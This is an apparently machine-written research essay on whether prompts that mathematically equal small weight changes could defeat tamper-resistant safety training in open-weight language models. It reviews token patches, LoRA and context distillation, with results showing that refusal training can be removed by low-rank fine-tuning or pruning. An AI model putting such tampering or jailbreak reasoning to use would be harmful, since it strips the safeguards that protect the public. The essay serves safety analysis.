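# If Prompts Act Like Weight Changes, What Remains of Tamper-Resistant Safety Training

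## How prompts, activations and weights shape what a model does

Tamper-resistant safety training aims to build safeguards into a large language model that survive attempts to remove them. These safeguards are trained behaviors, above all refusing to help with serious harm, and the usual way to remove them is to change the model's weights, the numbers inside it. Most of this work concerns models that anyone can download. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a prompt has the same effect on a model as a certain small change to its weights. If a small weight change can undo a safeguard, the right prompt might also be able to.

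A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, samples one, appends it to the text and repeats. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that stay the same from one conversation to the next. They also depend on the context, which is all the text available to the model when it produces the next token, including instructions, examples and its own earlier output. If the context contains three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, the model will usually translate the fourth, even though its weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning.

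### One token's path through a transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of similar layers called blocks. For the token "bank" in the sentence "The river burst its bank", the model first looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This starting vector is the same whether the sentence is about rivers or money. Each block then adds to this vector twice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard account of the two additions.

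The block first applies attention. It multiplies the vector for "bank" by a weight matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vector for every token up to and including "bank" by weight matrices to get that token's key and value. It then compares the query with each key to get a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one. If "river" has a large share, its value makes up much of what attention returns. A block runs many of these comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, and sums their results.

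The block adds that sum to the old vector and does not overwrite it. With x for the token's vector and C for the context, the result is

v = x + Attn(C, x).

The x standing alone on the right is the residual connection, which carries the old vector along unchanged.

Then comes the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), which transforms v:

MLP(v) = W₂ σ(W₁v + b₁) + b₂.

Here W₁ maps the vector to a longer one, often with four times as many entries, and W₂ maps the result back to the original number. σ is a simple nonlinear function (the original transformer set negative numbers to zero), and b₁ and b₂ are fixed vectors. The block adds this output as well, so the next block receives v + MLP(v). After the last block, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Because attention and the MLPs only add to the vector, its value at any depth is the starting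 vector plus everything they have contributed so far. Barez and colleagues, like most people in the field, call this running total the residual stream.

Recent models modify these components. Llama 3's MLP has an extra multiplicative gate, and DeepSeek-V3 routes each token through a few of many parallel MLPs. Most models also rescale the vector before each step, which the formulas above omit.

The MLP always processes each token's vector by itself. At "bank", it receives information about "river" only through what attention has already mixed into v. Removing the rest of the sentence therefore changes only the v that the MLP receives at that point. The theorem of Dherin and colleagues depends on this, since it replaces the changed input with changed MLP weights.

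### Places to intervene

Someone can change a model's output at several points on this path. The context is the easiest to reach, and rewriting it changes the information that attention combines. The model's earlier output is also part of the context, so a user who can write the opening words of an answer can influence the rest of it, because the model continues from those words.

A model's activations are the vectors it computes as it runs, and whoever runs the software can alter them mid-computation. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) defines activation addition as adding a chosen vector, called a steering vector, to the residual stream at some layer, so that the remaining layers continue from the sum. The weights don't change. A common way to get a steering vector is to average a model's activations over each of two contrasting groups of examples, such as polite and rude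 replies, and subtract one average from the other. The vector's direction determines what changes, and its length determines how much.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, alters the weights, through further training on new examples. Full fine-tuning may move every weight in the model. A much cheaper route is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains only a correction, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with

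W + BA.

If W is a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a typical size, it has 16,777,216 entries. B is 4096 by r and A is r by 4096, where r is the rank, so together they have 8,192 × r trainable numbers. At rank 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the correction takes 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the full matrix. At rank one it takes 8,192, or one for every 2,048 entries of W.

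In a rank-one change, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so for an input x the correction adds b multiplied by the dot product of a and x. This pushes the output along one fixed direction, strongly for inputs that line up with a and not at all for inputs at right angles to it. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, whose vectors have 12,288 entries. With rank 4, applied to two of the attention matrices in each block, the file holding the adaptation shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, BA can be added permanently into W, which gives an ordinary model of the same size and speed.

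A weight change of this kind is "small" if it takes few numbers to write down. The numbers themselves can be large, and so can their effect on behaviour.

### Safety training and tamper resistance

In pretraining, the first phase of training, a model learns to predict text. It will then continue harmful text about as readily as any other. Safety training comes later and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. In the simplest form, used in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Other forms use judgements about which of two answers is better to make the preferred kind more likely. All these forms change the same weights that hold everything else the model can do.

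Low-rank weight changes are enough to train or strengthen refusal. The LoRA paper just mentioned trains refusal through a low-rank correction, to disturb the model's reasoning less than full fine-tuning does. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) strengthens refusal with a rank-one addition to each matrix that writes to the residual stream. The models then refused a larger share of harmful requests and still answered harmless ones. A tool that can install or reinforce a safeguard with so little effort might also remove it easily, which is what tamper-resistant training aims to prevent.

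Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard by changing a model's weights or activations. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) proposes a way to measure it. A defender releases a model with a safeguard, and an adversary with full access to the weights modifies them within a limited compute budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. The safeguard counts as tamper-resistant if the model still scores well on a safety test afterwards, across a broad range of strong attacks. The model must also stay useful, because overwriting its weights with noise would defeat every attacker too. The adversary's compute budget must be well below what pretraining requires, since an adversary with that much compute could train a new model without safeguards.

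Tamper resistance comes in degrees. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that defenders can only hope to make this difficult. They also doubt that the number of fine-tuning steps, the usual measure, captures much of the difficulty, because a few thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

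The term is used in the debate over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because developers have few other safeguards for them. A company that keeps its weights private can filter what goes in and out, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw a faulty version. In 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update of GPT-4o that outside testers had found excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights. Casper and colleagues put that model's downloads at more than three million a month. Developers can release filters with an open-weight model, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users can trivially switch them off. Any remaining protection therefore has to be built into the weights and withstand tampering. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk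 Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) adds that one person's tampering can benefit many users, since the modified copy can circulate like the original.

Users can sometimes change private weights too. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's own servers, and *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that this can weaken safety training even when the customer's data are harmless and nobody intends it. A user's level of access, meaning what they can alter, therefore matters more than whether the model is open or closed.

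| Level of access | What the user can alter | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The context, apart from any instructions the provider adds | Anyone with a chat window |
| The start of the answer | The context, including the first words of the reply | Users of some programming interfaces; anyone running the model themselves |
| The activations | The vectors inside the model while it runs | Anyone running the model themselves |
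| The weights, through a provider's fine-tuning service | The weights, by way of training examples that the provider can screen | Customers of companies that offer the service |
| The weights, directly | Every number in the model, unobserved | Anyone with a downloaded or leaked copy |

A customer of a fine-tuning service can change a model's weights but not its activations, so the rows of the table are not strictly ordered by level of access. Someone with a downloaded copy can do everything in the table.

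### The inference

Tamirisa and colleagues deliberately left prompts out of their definition, which covers adversaries who fine-tune a model but not those who write jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a safeguard). *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction, between attacks through the input and changes to activations or weights. The division seems natural because writing a prompt and editing weights are different acts, and different people are in a position to do them.

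The equivalence between contexts and weight changes makes the distinction between prompting a model and changing its weights look less secure. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended this result from simplified models to the architectures used by Gemma, Llama and Mistral.

There is growing evidence that small weight changes can remove safety training. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) looked for the parts of Llama2-chat models that safety depends on and general usefulness does not. These made up about 3% of the weights or, measured by rank, 2.5% of the ranks, and removing them destroyed the models' safety while leaving them useful. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, subjected 21 open-weight models to nine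 kinds of tampering. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied, and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack, including five that their developers had specially hardened. Fine-tuning on harmful examples produced an average score of 0.81 with LoRA, which restricts the attacker to a low-rank change, and 0.82 with full fine-tuning, so the restriction made almost no difference.

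Put side by side, the two bodies of work suggest an argument:

1. Every context equals, in its effect, some weight change.
2. Some small weight changes remove safety training.
3. So some context removes it.

If the argument is sound, a user who can only write prompts has in principle the same control over a model as someone who holds its weights, and no safety training can withstand every adversarial context, meaning context written to make a model do what its safety training should prevent. A proof supports premise (1), and many experiments support premise (2). The step from (1) and (2) to (3) needs examining.

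## How the effect of a prompt can be rewritten as a change of weights

Premise (1), that every context has the same effect as some weight change, rests on a few lines of algebra. Dherin and colleagues compare two runs of a transformer block on the same token x, one with the context C before it and one without. They then look for a change to the MLP's weights that gives the run without C the same output as the run with it.

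### Deriving the token patch

Write A(C, x) for the vector that the MLP receives when the context is present, and A(x) for the one it receives when x stands alone. Their difference,

δ = A(C, x) − A(x),

is the context vector. It holds everything that the context contributes to this token at this block.

Call the MLP's first weight matrix W. Multiplying by it gives W A(C, x) with the context and W A(x) without. The aim is to find a matrix M that, when added to W, closes the gap:

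(W + M) A(x) = W A(C, x).

Subtracting W A(x) from both sides leaves the matching condition:

M A(x) = Wδ.

Any M that meets this condition works, because if the first product is the same as in the original run, the rest of the MLP receives the same numbers and gives the same output.

Many matrices meet the condition, because it fixes only what M does to a single vector. Dherin and colleagues pick the smallest, measured by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each row of M must have a particular dot product with A(x), namely the corresponding entry of Wδ. The shortest row that achieves this points along A(x), since any part at right angles to A(x) would add length and contribute nothing. Every row is therefore a multiple of A(x), and the solution is

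ΔW = (Wδ) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

Here A(x)ᵀ is A(x) written as a row, and ‖A(x)‖² is its squared length. Multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives Wδ, as required. The rank-one matrix ΔW is the token patch, and it exists whenever A(x) is not zero.

Take a block whose vectors have only two entries, with W = diag(2, 1), the matrix that doubles the first entry and leaves the second alone. Suppose that A(x) = (1, 0) and that the context moves it to (1, 2). Then δ = (0, 2), Wδ = (0, 2) and ‖A(x)‖² = 1, so, writing a matrix as a list of its rows,

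ΔW = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

With the context, the original W turns (1, 2) into (2, 2). The patched matrix [[2, 0], [2, 1]] produces the same output from (1, 0) without the context.

Another token in the same text needs a different patch. Suppose its vector is (0, 1) without the context and (3, 1) with it, so the correct product is (6, 1). The first token's patch has no effect on vectors at right angles to (1, 0), so it leaves this token's product at (0, 1). The patch [[0, 6], [0, 0]] gives the correct product. Each new token of an answer likewise needs a new patch, so a static patch, one fixed change meant to replace them all, is in general only an approximation.

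The token patch corrects the MLP's output but not the block's, because the residual connection also adds the MLP's input to the block's output. Without the context that input is A(x), so the block's output is short by exactly δ. Dherin and colleagues correct this by adding δ to b₂, the fixed vector added at the end of the MLP. In the example, the original block returns (1, 2) plus the MLP's output. The patched block returns (1, 0) plus the same output, plus (0, 2) from the changed b₂. A context's effect on one token at one block thus has two parts, a rank-one change to a matrix and an added vector. Adding the vector is the same operation as activation addition, with δ as the steering vector.

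The derivation also works when only part of the context is removed. If a prompt contains an instruction and ten examples, a patch can replace the examples while the instruction stays in the prompt.

### From one block to current models

A full model needs a patch at every block, calculated in order from the first block to the last. With its patch, the first block produces the same output for the token as in the original run. The second block therefore receives the correct input vector, and the same formula gives its patch and those of the later blocks. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, proved the result for any block and any position in the text, including blocks that normalise a vector before passing it to attention or the MLP.

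Newer models such as Llama and Gemma have no b₂ to which δ can be added. Their gated MLPs also have two input matrices, while the original design had one. Goldwaser and colleagues address both differences by identifying two properties a block must have for an exact patch to exist.

The first part of the MLP has to be *input-controllable*, meaning that for any change in its input, some change in its parameters has the same effect, as long as the input is not zero. Matrix multiplication has this property, by the formula above. A gated MLP needs one rank-one patch for each of its two input matrices.

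The last part has to be *output-controllable*, meaning that some change in its parameters can shift its output by any desired vector. Adding a fixed vector qualifies, and so does multiplying by a matrix. If y is the vector that reaches the MLP's output matrix, adding the rank-one matrix δyᵀ/‖y‖² to that matrix shifts the result by δ. Goldwaser and colleagues prove that a residual block with both properties has an exact patch, provided the vectors involved are not zero. Input control corrects what the MLP computes, and output control supplies the δ missing from the residual path.

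| Design of the block | Example | Where the missing δ goes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector b₂ at the end of the MLP | The original transformer | Into b₂ |
| Output matrix with no b₂ | Llama, Falcon | Into a rank-one change to the output matrix |
| Normalisation with a trainable scale after the MLP | Gemma | Into the scale, entry by entry |
| Several parallel MLPs, of which a router uses a few (mixture of experts) | Mixtral | Into the output weights of each MLP in use |
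| Attention and MLP side by side | GPT-J | Into the MLP's output weights; the input needs no patch, since this MLP never receives attention's output |

Gemma needs more care because the last step of its MLP multiplies each entry of a vector h by a trainable number. Shifting entry i of the result by δᵢ requires changing that number by δᵢ/hᵢ, which is impossible if hᵢ is zero and δᵢ is not. The theorem for Gemma therefore assumes that h has no zero entries.

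Without the trainable scale, the equivalence can fail. RMSNorm, the normalisation that Gemma uses, rescales every vector with d entries to length √d. If no scale follows it, the MLP's contribution always lies on a sphere of that radius, so changing the weights can move it by at most the diameter, 2√d. Attention has no such limit, so if a context shifts the token by more than 2√d, no weight patch in that block can reproduce the shift exactly. Goldwaser and colleagues say that no real model is built this way.

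### What the numerical checks test

Since the result is an algebraic identity, experiments on it mostly measure rounding error. Dherin and colleagues used a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression. Each prompt gives the values of an unknown linear function at some points, and the model predicts the value at a new point. At each block, the original run with the context and the patched run without it agreed to about 10⁻⁶. Innocenti and Achour found a similarly close match in a five-layer model.

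Goldwaser and colleagues extended this to real language models. One of their prompts asked Gemma 3 1B for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. For each token of the answer, they ran the model on the full text, recorded every block's output, and computed weight patches that reproduced those outputs from the latest token alone. In 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model's top-ranked next token always matched the original's. In bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, it matched 87.5% of the time.

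The trouble came from dividing by hᵢ, which produces huge numbers when hᵢ is close to zero. A more stable version of the patch puts most of the correction into the MLP's output matrix and leaves only a small remainder for the scale. With this version, agreement in bfloat16 returned to 100%. Falcon-7B, which has no normalisation after the MLP, matched perfectly in bfloat16 without the extra step. The method also worked on Gemma 3 4B with an image in the context.

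These percentages describe one token at a time. Whenever the two models produced different tokens, the researchers recorded the mismatch and made the patched model continue with the original model's token, so errors could not build up over a sentence. They also computed a new patch at every step that encoded the prompt and everything generated so far.

Computing a patch this way requires running the model on the prompt that the patch replaces. The patch gives nobody a new ability, since the prompt had already produced whatever the patched model outputs. Dherin and colleagues call the weight change implicit because the model doesn't compute the patch itself. Goldwaser and colleagues add that their proof does not show that a transformer carries out any such procedure when it reads a prompt.

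### Whether prompting is a kind of gradient descent

The evidence for premise (2) comes largely from fine-tuning. That evidence would also apply to prompts if a prompt changed a model the way fine-tuning on the same text does. Before the token patch appeared, several groups had already argued that prompts do something close to this.

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent. It measures a model's error on some examples with a formula called the loss, works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For a single matrix trained on inputs xᵢ with known answers, one step adds a sum of rank-one matrices, eᵢxᵢᵀ, where eᵢ is proportional to the error on example i. For a new input x, this step changes the output by

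Σ eᵢ (xᵢ · x).

This is the formula for attention without the softmax. The new input acts as the query, the training inputs as keys and the errors as values.

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) showed that if attention had no softmax, the examples in a prompt would have exactly the same effect as a weight change built from their keys and values. They concluded that in-context learning is a form of implicit fine-tuning. But the transformers used in practice do have the softmax, as *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) points out.

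von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found weights with which one attention layer, again without softmax, performs exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples in its context. When they trained such a layer on regression problems, its predictions were almost identical to those of a gradient step. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that transformers with softmax can also carry out gradient descent on a linear model. But the predictions of their trained 16-layer transformer were much closer to ordinary least squares, which solves the regression problem exactly, than to a single gradient step.

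Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) observed in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that papers in this area use "gradient descent" in two senses. In the regression papers, it trains a small linear model that exists only in the transformer's activations. Dai and colleagues mean gradient descent on the transformer's own weights. Only their version would link prompts to the fine-tuning that removes safeguards, so the evidence for it matters most here.

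Dai and colleagues tested this idea on two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six classification tasks. They either put up to 32 examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the models' key and value matrices on the same examples for one pass. Of the wrong answers that fine-tuning corrected, examples in the prompt also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. This overlap is limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because prompting was much more accurate overall. On one sentiment task, the smaller model scored 92.7% with examples in its prompt and 73.9% after fine-tuning. At that accuracy, prompting would have produced the right answer to most of those questions whatever the mechanism.

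Dai and colleagues also compared the directions in which prompting and fine-tuning shifted the output of attention. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the average similarity was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, compared with roughly zero for random shifts. Deutch and colleagues showed that the way Dai and colleagues normalised the vectors inflates this score. Two unrelated random shifts can score 0.25 if they are large enough.

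Deutch and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a corrected measure and added an untrained network with random weights, which could not learn from examples in its context. This untrained network scored at least as high as the trained model on four of five tasks. A second measure, based on how attention is distributed over the text, gave the hypothesis more support because the trained model scored clearly higher on three tasks and about the same on the other two.

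They also pointed out that a prompt's effect on a layer's output depends only on the layers before it, while fine-tuning's change to a layer's weights also depends on the layers after it, because the error signal travels backwards from the output. A modified gradient descent that trains each layer separately came closer to in-context learning, raising the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. *In-Context Learning behaves as a greedy layer-wise gradient descent algorithm* also reports a layer-by-layer resemblance, starting from a simplified attention layer.

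Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) objected in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the regression papers show what some transformer weights can do, but not what ordinary pretraining produces. Scaled to the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction of von Oswald and colleagues would need key and query matrices with more than 99.99% zero entries. The real matrices are far less sparse.

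Shen and colleagues also argued that in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to the order of examples. Reordering the examples in a prompt can change the answer, but order makes no difference to gradient descent on a whole batch, which averages over the examples. Deutch and colleagues replied that gradient descent on one example at a time does depend on order, and that Dai and colleagues had used this version. But Shen and colleagues had also tested such variants, and found in-context learning considerably more sensitive to order than any of them.

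In LLaMA-7B, the model's ten highest-ranked tokens also differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between two orderings of the same prompt. However, the fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over at most eight examples and overfitted badly. On a news classification task, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. A shorter run might have ended closer to the prompted model. Even so, these experiments don't support a general equivalence between prompting a language model and fine-tuning it.

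The token patch avoids these objections because it is exact by construction. It needs no change to the softmax, and if reordering the examples changes the model's output, the patch changes with it. Dherin and colleagues also give it a gradient-descent form. They add the context one token at a time and compute the patch after each addition, which produces a sequence of matrices

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + Gᵢ,

where Gᵢ is the effect of the newest context token. Each step is then a gradient step of size h on the loss

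Lᵢ(W) = −trace(GᵢᵀW) / h.

The trace here is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of Gᵢ and W, so the loss is linear in W and its gradient is −Gᵢ/h for every W. A gradient descent step with step size h therefore adds exactly Gᵢ to W.

This derivation does not depend on where Gᵢ came from. Dherin and colleagues note that any sequence of additive updates can be written as gradient steps by choosing a suitable loss for each one. Even a sequence of random matrices would qualify. Goldwaser and colleagues derive the same kind of losses for Llama-style and Gemma-style blocks and present them as evidence that the patches are more than an algebraic rearrangement, but the derivation cannot show this because it works for any sequence of updates.

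### A patch exists even in an untrained network

The same objection applies to the token patch. For any nonzero vector a and any vector t, the rank-one matrix taᵀ/‖a‖² maps a to t. The token patch is this matrix with a = A(x) and t = Wδ, so linear algebra guarantees that it exists, regardless of what the network has learned.

Exact token patches exist even for a network with random weights, which cannot learn anything from its context, and for a trained model reading gibberish. Dherin and colleagues note that attention isn't necessary either, because the theorem still holds if a recurrent network replaces attention. Since the patches exist whether or not a network learns in context, their existence cannot explain in-context learning or show that a prompt acts on a model in the same way as fine-tuning.

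The patch is not even the only one of its kind. Dherin and colleagues prove that, for any vector w that isn't at right angles to A(x), the matrix

(Wδ) wᵀ / (w · A(x))

is a rank-one patch that works equally well for the token in question. In the earlier example, w = (1, 1) gives [[0, 0], [2, 2]]. With this patch, (1, 0) again becomes (2, 2). But the input (0, 1), which the smallest patch leaves unaffected, now produces (0, 3) where it used to produce (0, 1). The prompt's effect on one token doesn't determine what the weight change does to other inputs. The choice of the smallest patch settles that, and it is the researchers' choice.

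Dherin and colleagues accept that the gradient-descent form means little by itself. They think the substance is in what each gradient measures, which is the marginal effect of one more context token. They offer three pieces of evidence that these effects can amount to learning.

In the special case of a layer without softmax and with weights chosen for the purpose, the weight patch for a list of regression examples has exactly the effect of one gradient step on the squared error. This matches the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, and both show what is possible with the right weights.

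The second is an experiment with a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression with two-dimensional inputs. They gave it a growing list of examples and computed the token patch as the list grew. Separately, they fine-tuned the MLP's weights on the same examples, one at a time, with a learning rate tuned for the task. Both methods reduced the error on new points in similar ways, and the two weight changes were closely aligned in direction throughout.

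The third experiment replaced attention with a recurrent network and measured how much the patch changed with each new example. The changes shrank towards zero as examples accumulated with attention but stayed erratic with the recurrent network, which fits the observation that recurrent networks are worse at learning in context. So although the existence of a patch isn't informative, its size and direction can be.

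This reply answers part of the objection, because the patches resemble real fine-tuning in at least one trained model, which the linear algebra does not guarantee. But that model has a single layer and was trained only to do in-context regression, a limitation that Shen and colleagues criticised in the earlier work. The comparison also lacks an untrained network as a baseline, and Deutch and colleagues showed how much difference that can make. Neither Dherin and colleagues nor Goldwaser and colleagues compare the patches with fine-tuning in a language model, let alone fine-tuning that removes refusals. Whether many-shot prompting with harmful examples resembles harmful fine-tuning has to be tested directly.

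Premise (1) is therefore true, but it supports the argument less than it seems to. Its weight change reproduces a prompt's effect on one token, after someone has run the prompt, whereas the weight changes in premise (2) stay fixed while the model answers many harmful requests.

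## One fixed weight change in place of a prompt

A token patch is exact because it has to be right about only one vector. One fixed matrix can sometimes serve two. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that the context shifts the second token, (0, 1), by (1, 0) instead of (3, 0). Its patch is then [[0, 2], [0, 0]]. The two inputs are at right angles, so neither patch interferes with the other, and their sum serves both tokens:

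[[0, 0], [2, 0]] + [[0, 2], [0, 0]] = [[0, 2], [2, 0]].

Unlike the token patches, this matrix has rank two.

A third token usually causes trouble. Any matrix that is right for the first two must map (1, 1) to (2, 2), the sum of what it does to (1, 0) and (0, 1). That is correct only if the context happens to shift (1, 1) by (1, 2), the sum of the other two shifts. If the context leaves (1, 1) where it is, no fixed matrix works for all three. The one with the smallest total squared error is

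[[−2/3, 4/3], [4/3, −2/3]],

and it is wrong for every token, by 2/3 in each entry.

When token vectors have d entries, one matrix can exactly reproduce the context's effect on up to d tokens, as long as none of their vectors is a linear combination of the others. The matrix's rank can grow with each token. Beyond d tokens, an exact match requires the context's effect to follow a single linear rule, which softmax attention doesn't guarantee. A prompt that sets a chatbot's tone affects every token of every later message, and a conversation can soon contain far more than d tokens.

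### Fitting a static patch

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues fit such a patch to examples in *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025). They run the model on each example with and without an instruction. For token i, let aᵢ be the vector that reaches the MLP without the instruction, and δᵢ the shift the instruction causes in that vector. Like the token patch, the static patch has two parts.

The first is a vector chosen to be as close as possible to all the shifts. Their average, (1/n) Σ δᵢ, has the smallest total squared error. This is one justification for the usual way of computing steering vectors, which also averages differences between activations.

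The second is a matrix M that should map each aᵢ to Wδᵢ. Minimising Σ ‖Maᵢ − Wδᵢ‖² gives

M = (Σ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

The first factor is the sum of one rank-one matrix per token. The second corrects for overlap between the inputs, and this correction produced the compromise in the three-token example. If the inputs are d orthogonal unit vectors, the second factor is the identity and M is the sum of the token patches.

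The inverse exists only if the aᵢ span the whole space, which takes at least d tokens. Mazzawi and colleagues used Gemma 3 1B, where d is 1,152, and fitted most of their patches to five or ten short examples, which contain fewer tokens than that. Many matrices then fit the examples equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. A penalty on large entries would select one of these matrices, but most of the experiments did not use a penalty.

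Dherin and colleagues had already found, in a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, that a static patch fitted to one or two inputs worked much better on those inputs than on new ones. The gap narrowed steadily as they fitted the patch to more inputs, up to 100.

For a full language model, Mazzawi and colleagues go through the blocks in order. At each block they compare the original model, which reads the instruction, with the partly patched model, which doesn't, and update the patch to reduce the difference. They can repeat this over several rounds with smaller steps.

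| Task | Original model with the prompt | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three single-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity of rewritten comments (90.5% before rewriting) | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Similarity of those rewrites to reference versions | 68.1 | 62.2 |
| Translating single French words, scored by similarity of meaning | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translating single Spanish words, scored the same way | 98.4% | 95.0% |
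| Naming a country's capital, or a capital's country | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recalling 32 new facts | 100% | 91% |

The arithmetic result is impressive for ten examples, though the problems were easy and the 100% is the best test score over ten rounds of updates. On toxic comments, the patch removed as much toxicity as the prompt did but kept less of the meaning. The patch did badly on capitals, even though the model could already produce many of the answers and needed only an indication of which kind to give.

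The new facts were made-up dictionary entries, and the patched model recalled them well when questions used the same wordings as those used to fit the patch. With different wordings, accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7% on 32 entries and from 100% to 83.3% on four. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. This is expected from the algebra, since a new wording produces vectors that weren't used to fit the patch.

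### Where the conversion is exact

Without softmax, as Dai and colleagues showed, a context does have a fixed replacement. Attention then returns, for a query q,

Σ (q · kⱼ) vⱼ = (Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q,

where kⱼ and vⱼ are the keys and values of the tokens in view. The context's share of the bracket is a matrix that doesn't depend on q. Someone can save that matrix, delete the context and get the same output for every later token.

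*Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a family of models that replace softmax with a simpler function. The tokens must attend only to earlier ones, and the proof is simplest if the model encodes relative positions. The existing key and value weights can't generally absorb the saved matrix, because they return zero for an all-zero input whatever their values, while the context still contributes something. Chen and colleagues therefore add a new term to each attention layer to hold the matrix. Putting the change in the MLP wouldn't achieve the same thing, because the token patch that Dherin and colleagues work out for this kind of attention still depends on the token.

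In a 12-layer model without softmax, the conversion did not reduce accuracy. The task was to continue strings in which certain letters are each followed by the same letter every time they appear. The model scored 99.95% with the earlier text in its context, 2.23% without it, and 99.95% again after the conversion.

With softmax, the weight on each context token depends exponentially on q, and also on every other token because the weights must add up to one. No single matrix can reproduce this, so for GPT-2, Chen and colleagues approximated the softmax before converting the context. Removing the context changed the model's output scores by 16.56% on average, and the conversion reduced that difference to 9.17%. In one example, they removed a sentence about Bill Gates's birthplace and asked both the original and converted models to continue "He is the CEO of". The original model named a cryptocurrency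 exchange, and the converted model answered Microsoft.

Some newer models combine linear and full attention. Qwen3.5-4B, the main test model in *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026), has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. The full-attention layers still rule out an exact conversion by this method.

### Training a model to do without the prompt

Context distillation gives up on a formula and uses training. Two copies of the same model answer the same questions. The teacher sees the context and the student doesn't, and gradient descent changes the student's weights until its answers resemble the teacher's. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the goal as minimising

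KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p′(y | x) ),

where c is the context, x a question and y an answer, p and p′ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the second distribution is from the first.

The student model has to be trained without the prompt in its input. *P^2O* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on solutions it had produced with the help of an extra prompt. When the prompt stayed in the input during training, the model came to depend on it and scored 55.6% without it. When distillation removed the prompt from the training input, the model scored 65.2%, compared with 60.5% for ordinary training that never used such prompts.

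The results of distillation also depend on which questions the student has practised. On 100 passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, Charakorn and colleagues distilled each passage into a rank-8 LoRA correction. When the student trained on the test question itself, it kept 98.8% of the score the model gets by reading the passage. When it trained on 100 other questions about the passage, it kept 65.0%, after more than ten minutes of computation per passage. A good score on the practised questions is therefore a poor measure of how much of a context the weights hold. More practice questions did help, as more inputs had helped the static patch.

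### Networks that write the weight change

Doc-to-LoRA, built by Charakorn and colleagues, avoids the separate training run for each text. It is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. In less than a second, it turns a document into an adapter, which is a low-rank correction stored separately from the model. The researchers trained it on about 3.2 million texts with the distillation goal given above. With an adapter for an unseen text, a small Gemma model answering without the passage kept 82.5% of its SQuAD score. On three sets of questions about longer documents, it kept about 86%, 48% and 53%.

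These adapters also hurt the model's performance on questions unrelated to the document. An adapter encoding an unrelated book chapter lowered the model's SQuAD score from 0.175 to 0.126, and one encoding the sentence "You are a useful assistant" lowered it from 0.201 to 0.096. Ordinary distillation caused no such drop. Charakorn and colleagues suspect the drop comes from the network's training data, which contained only questions about the document.

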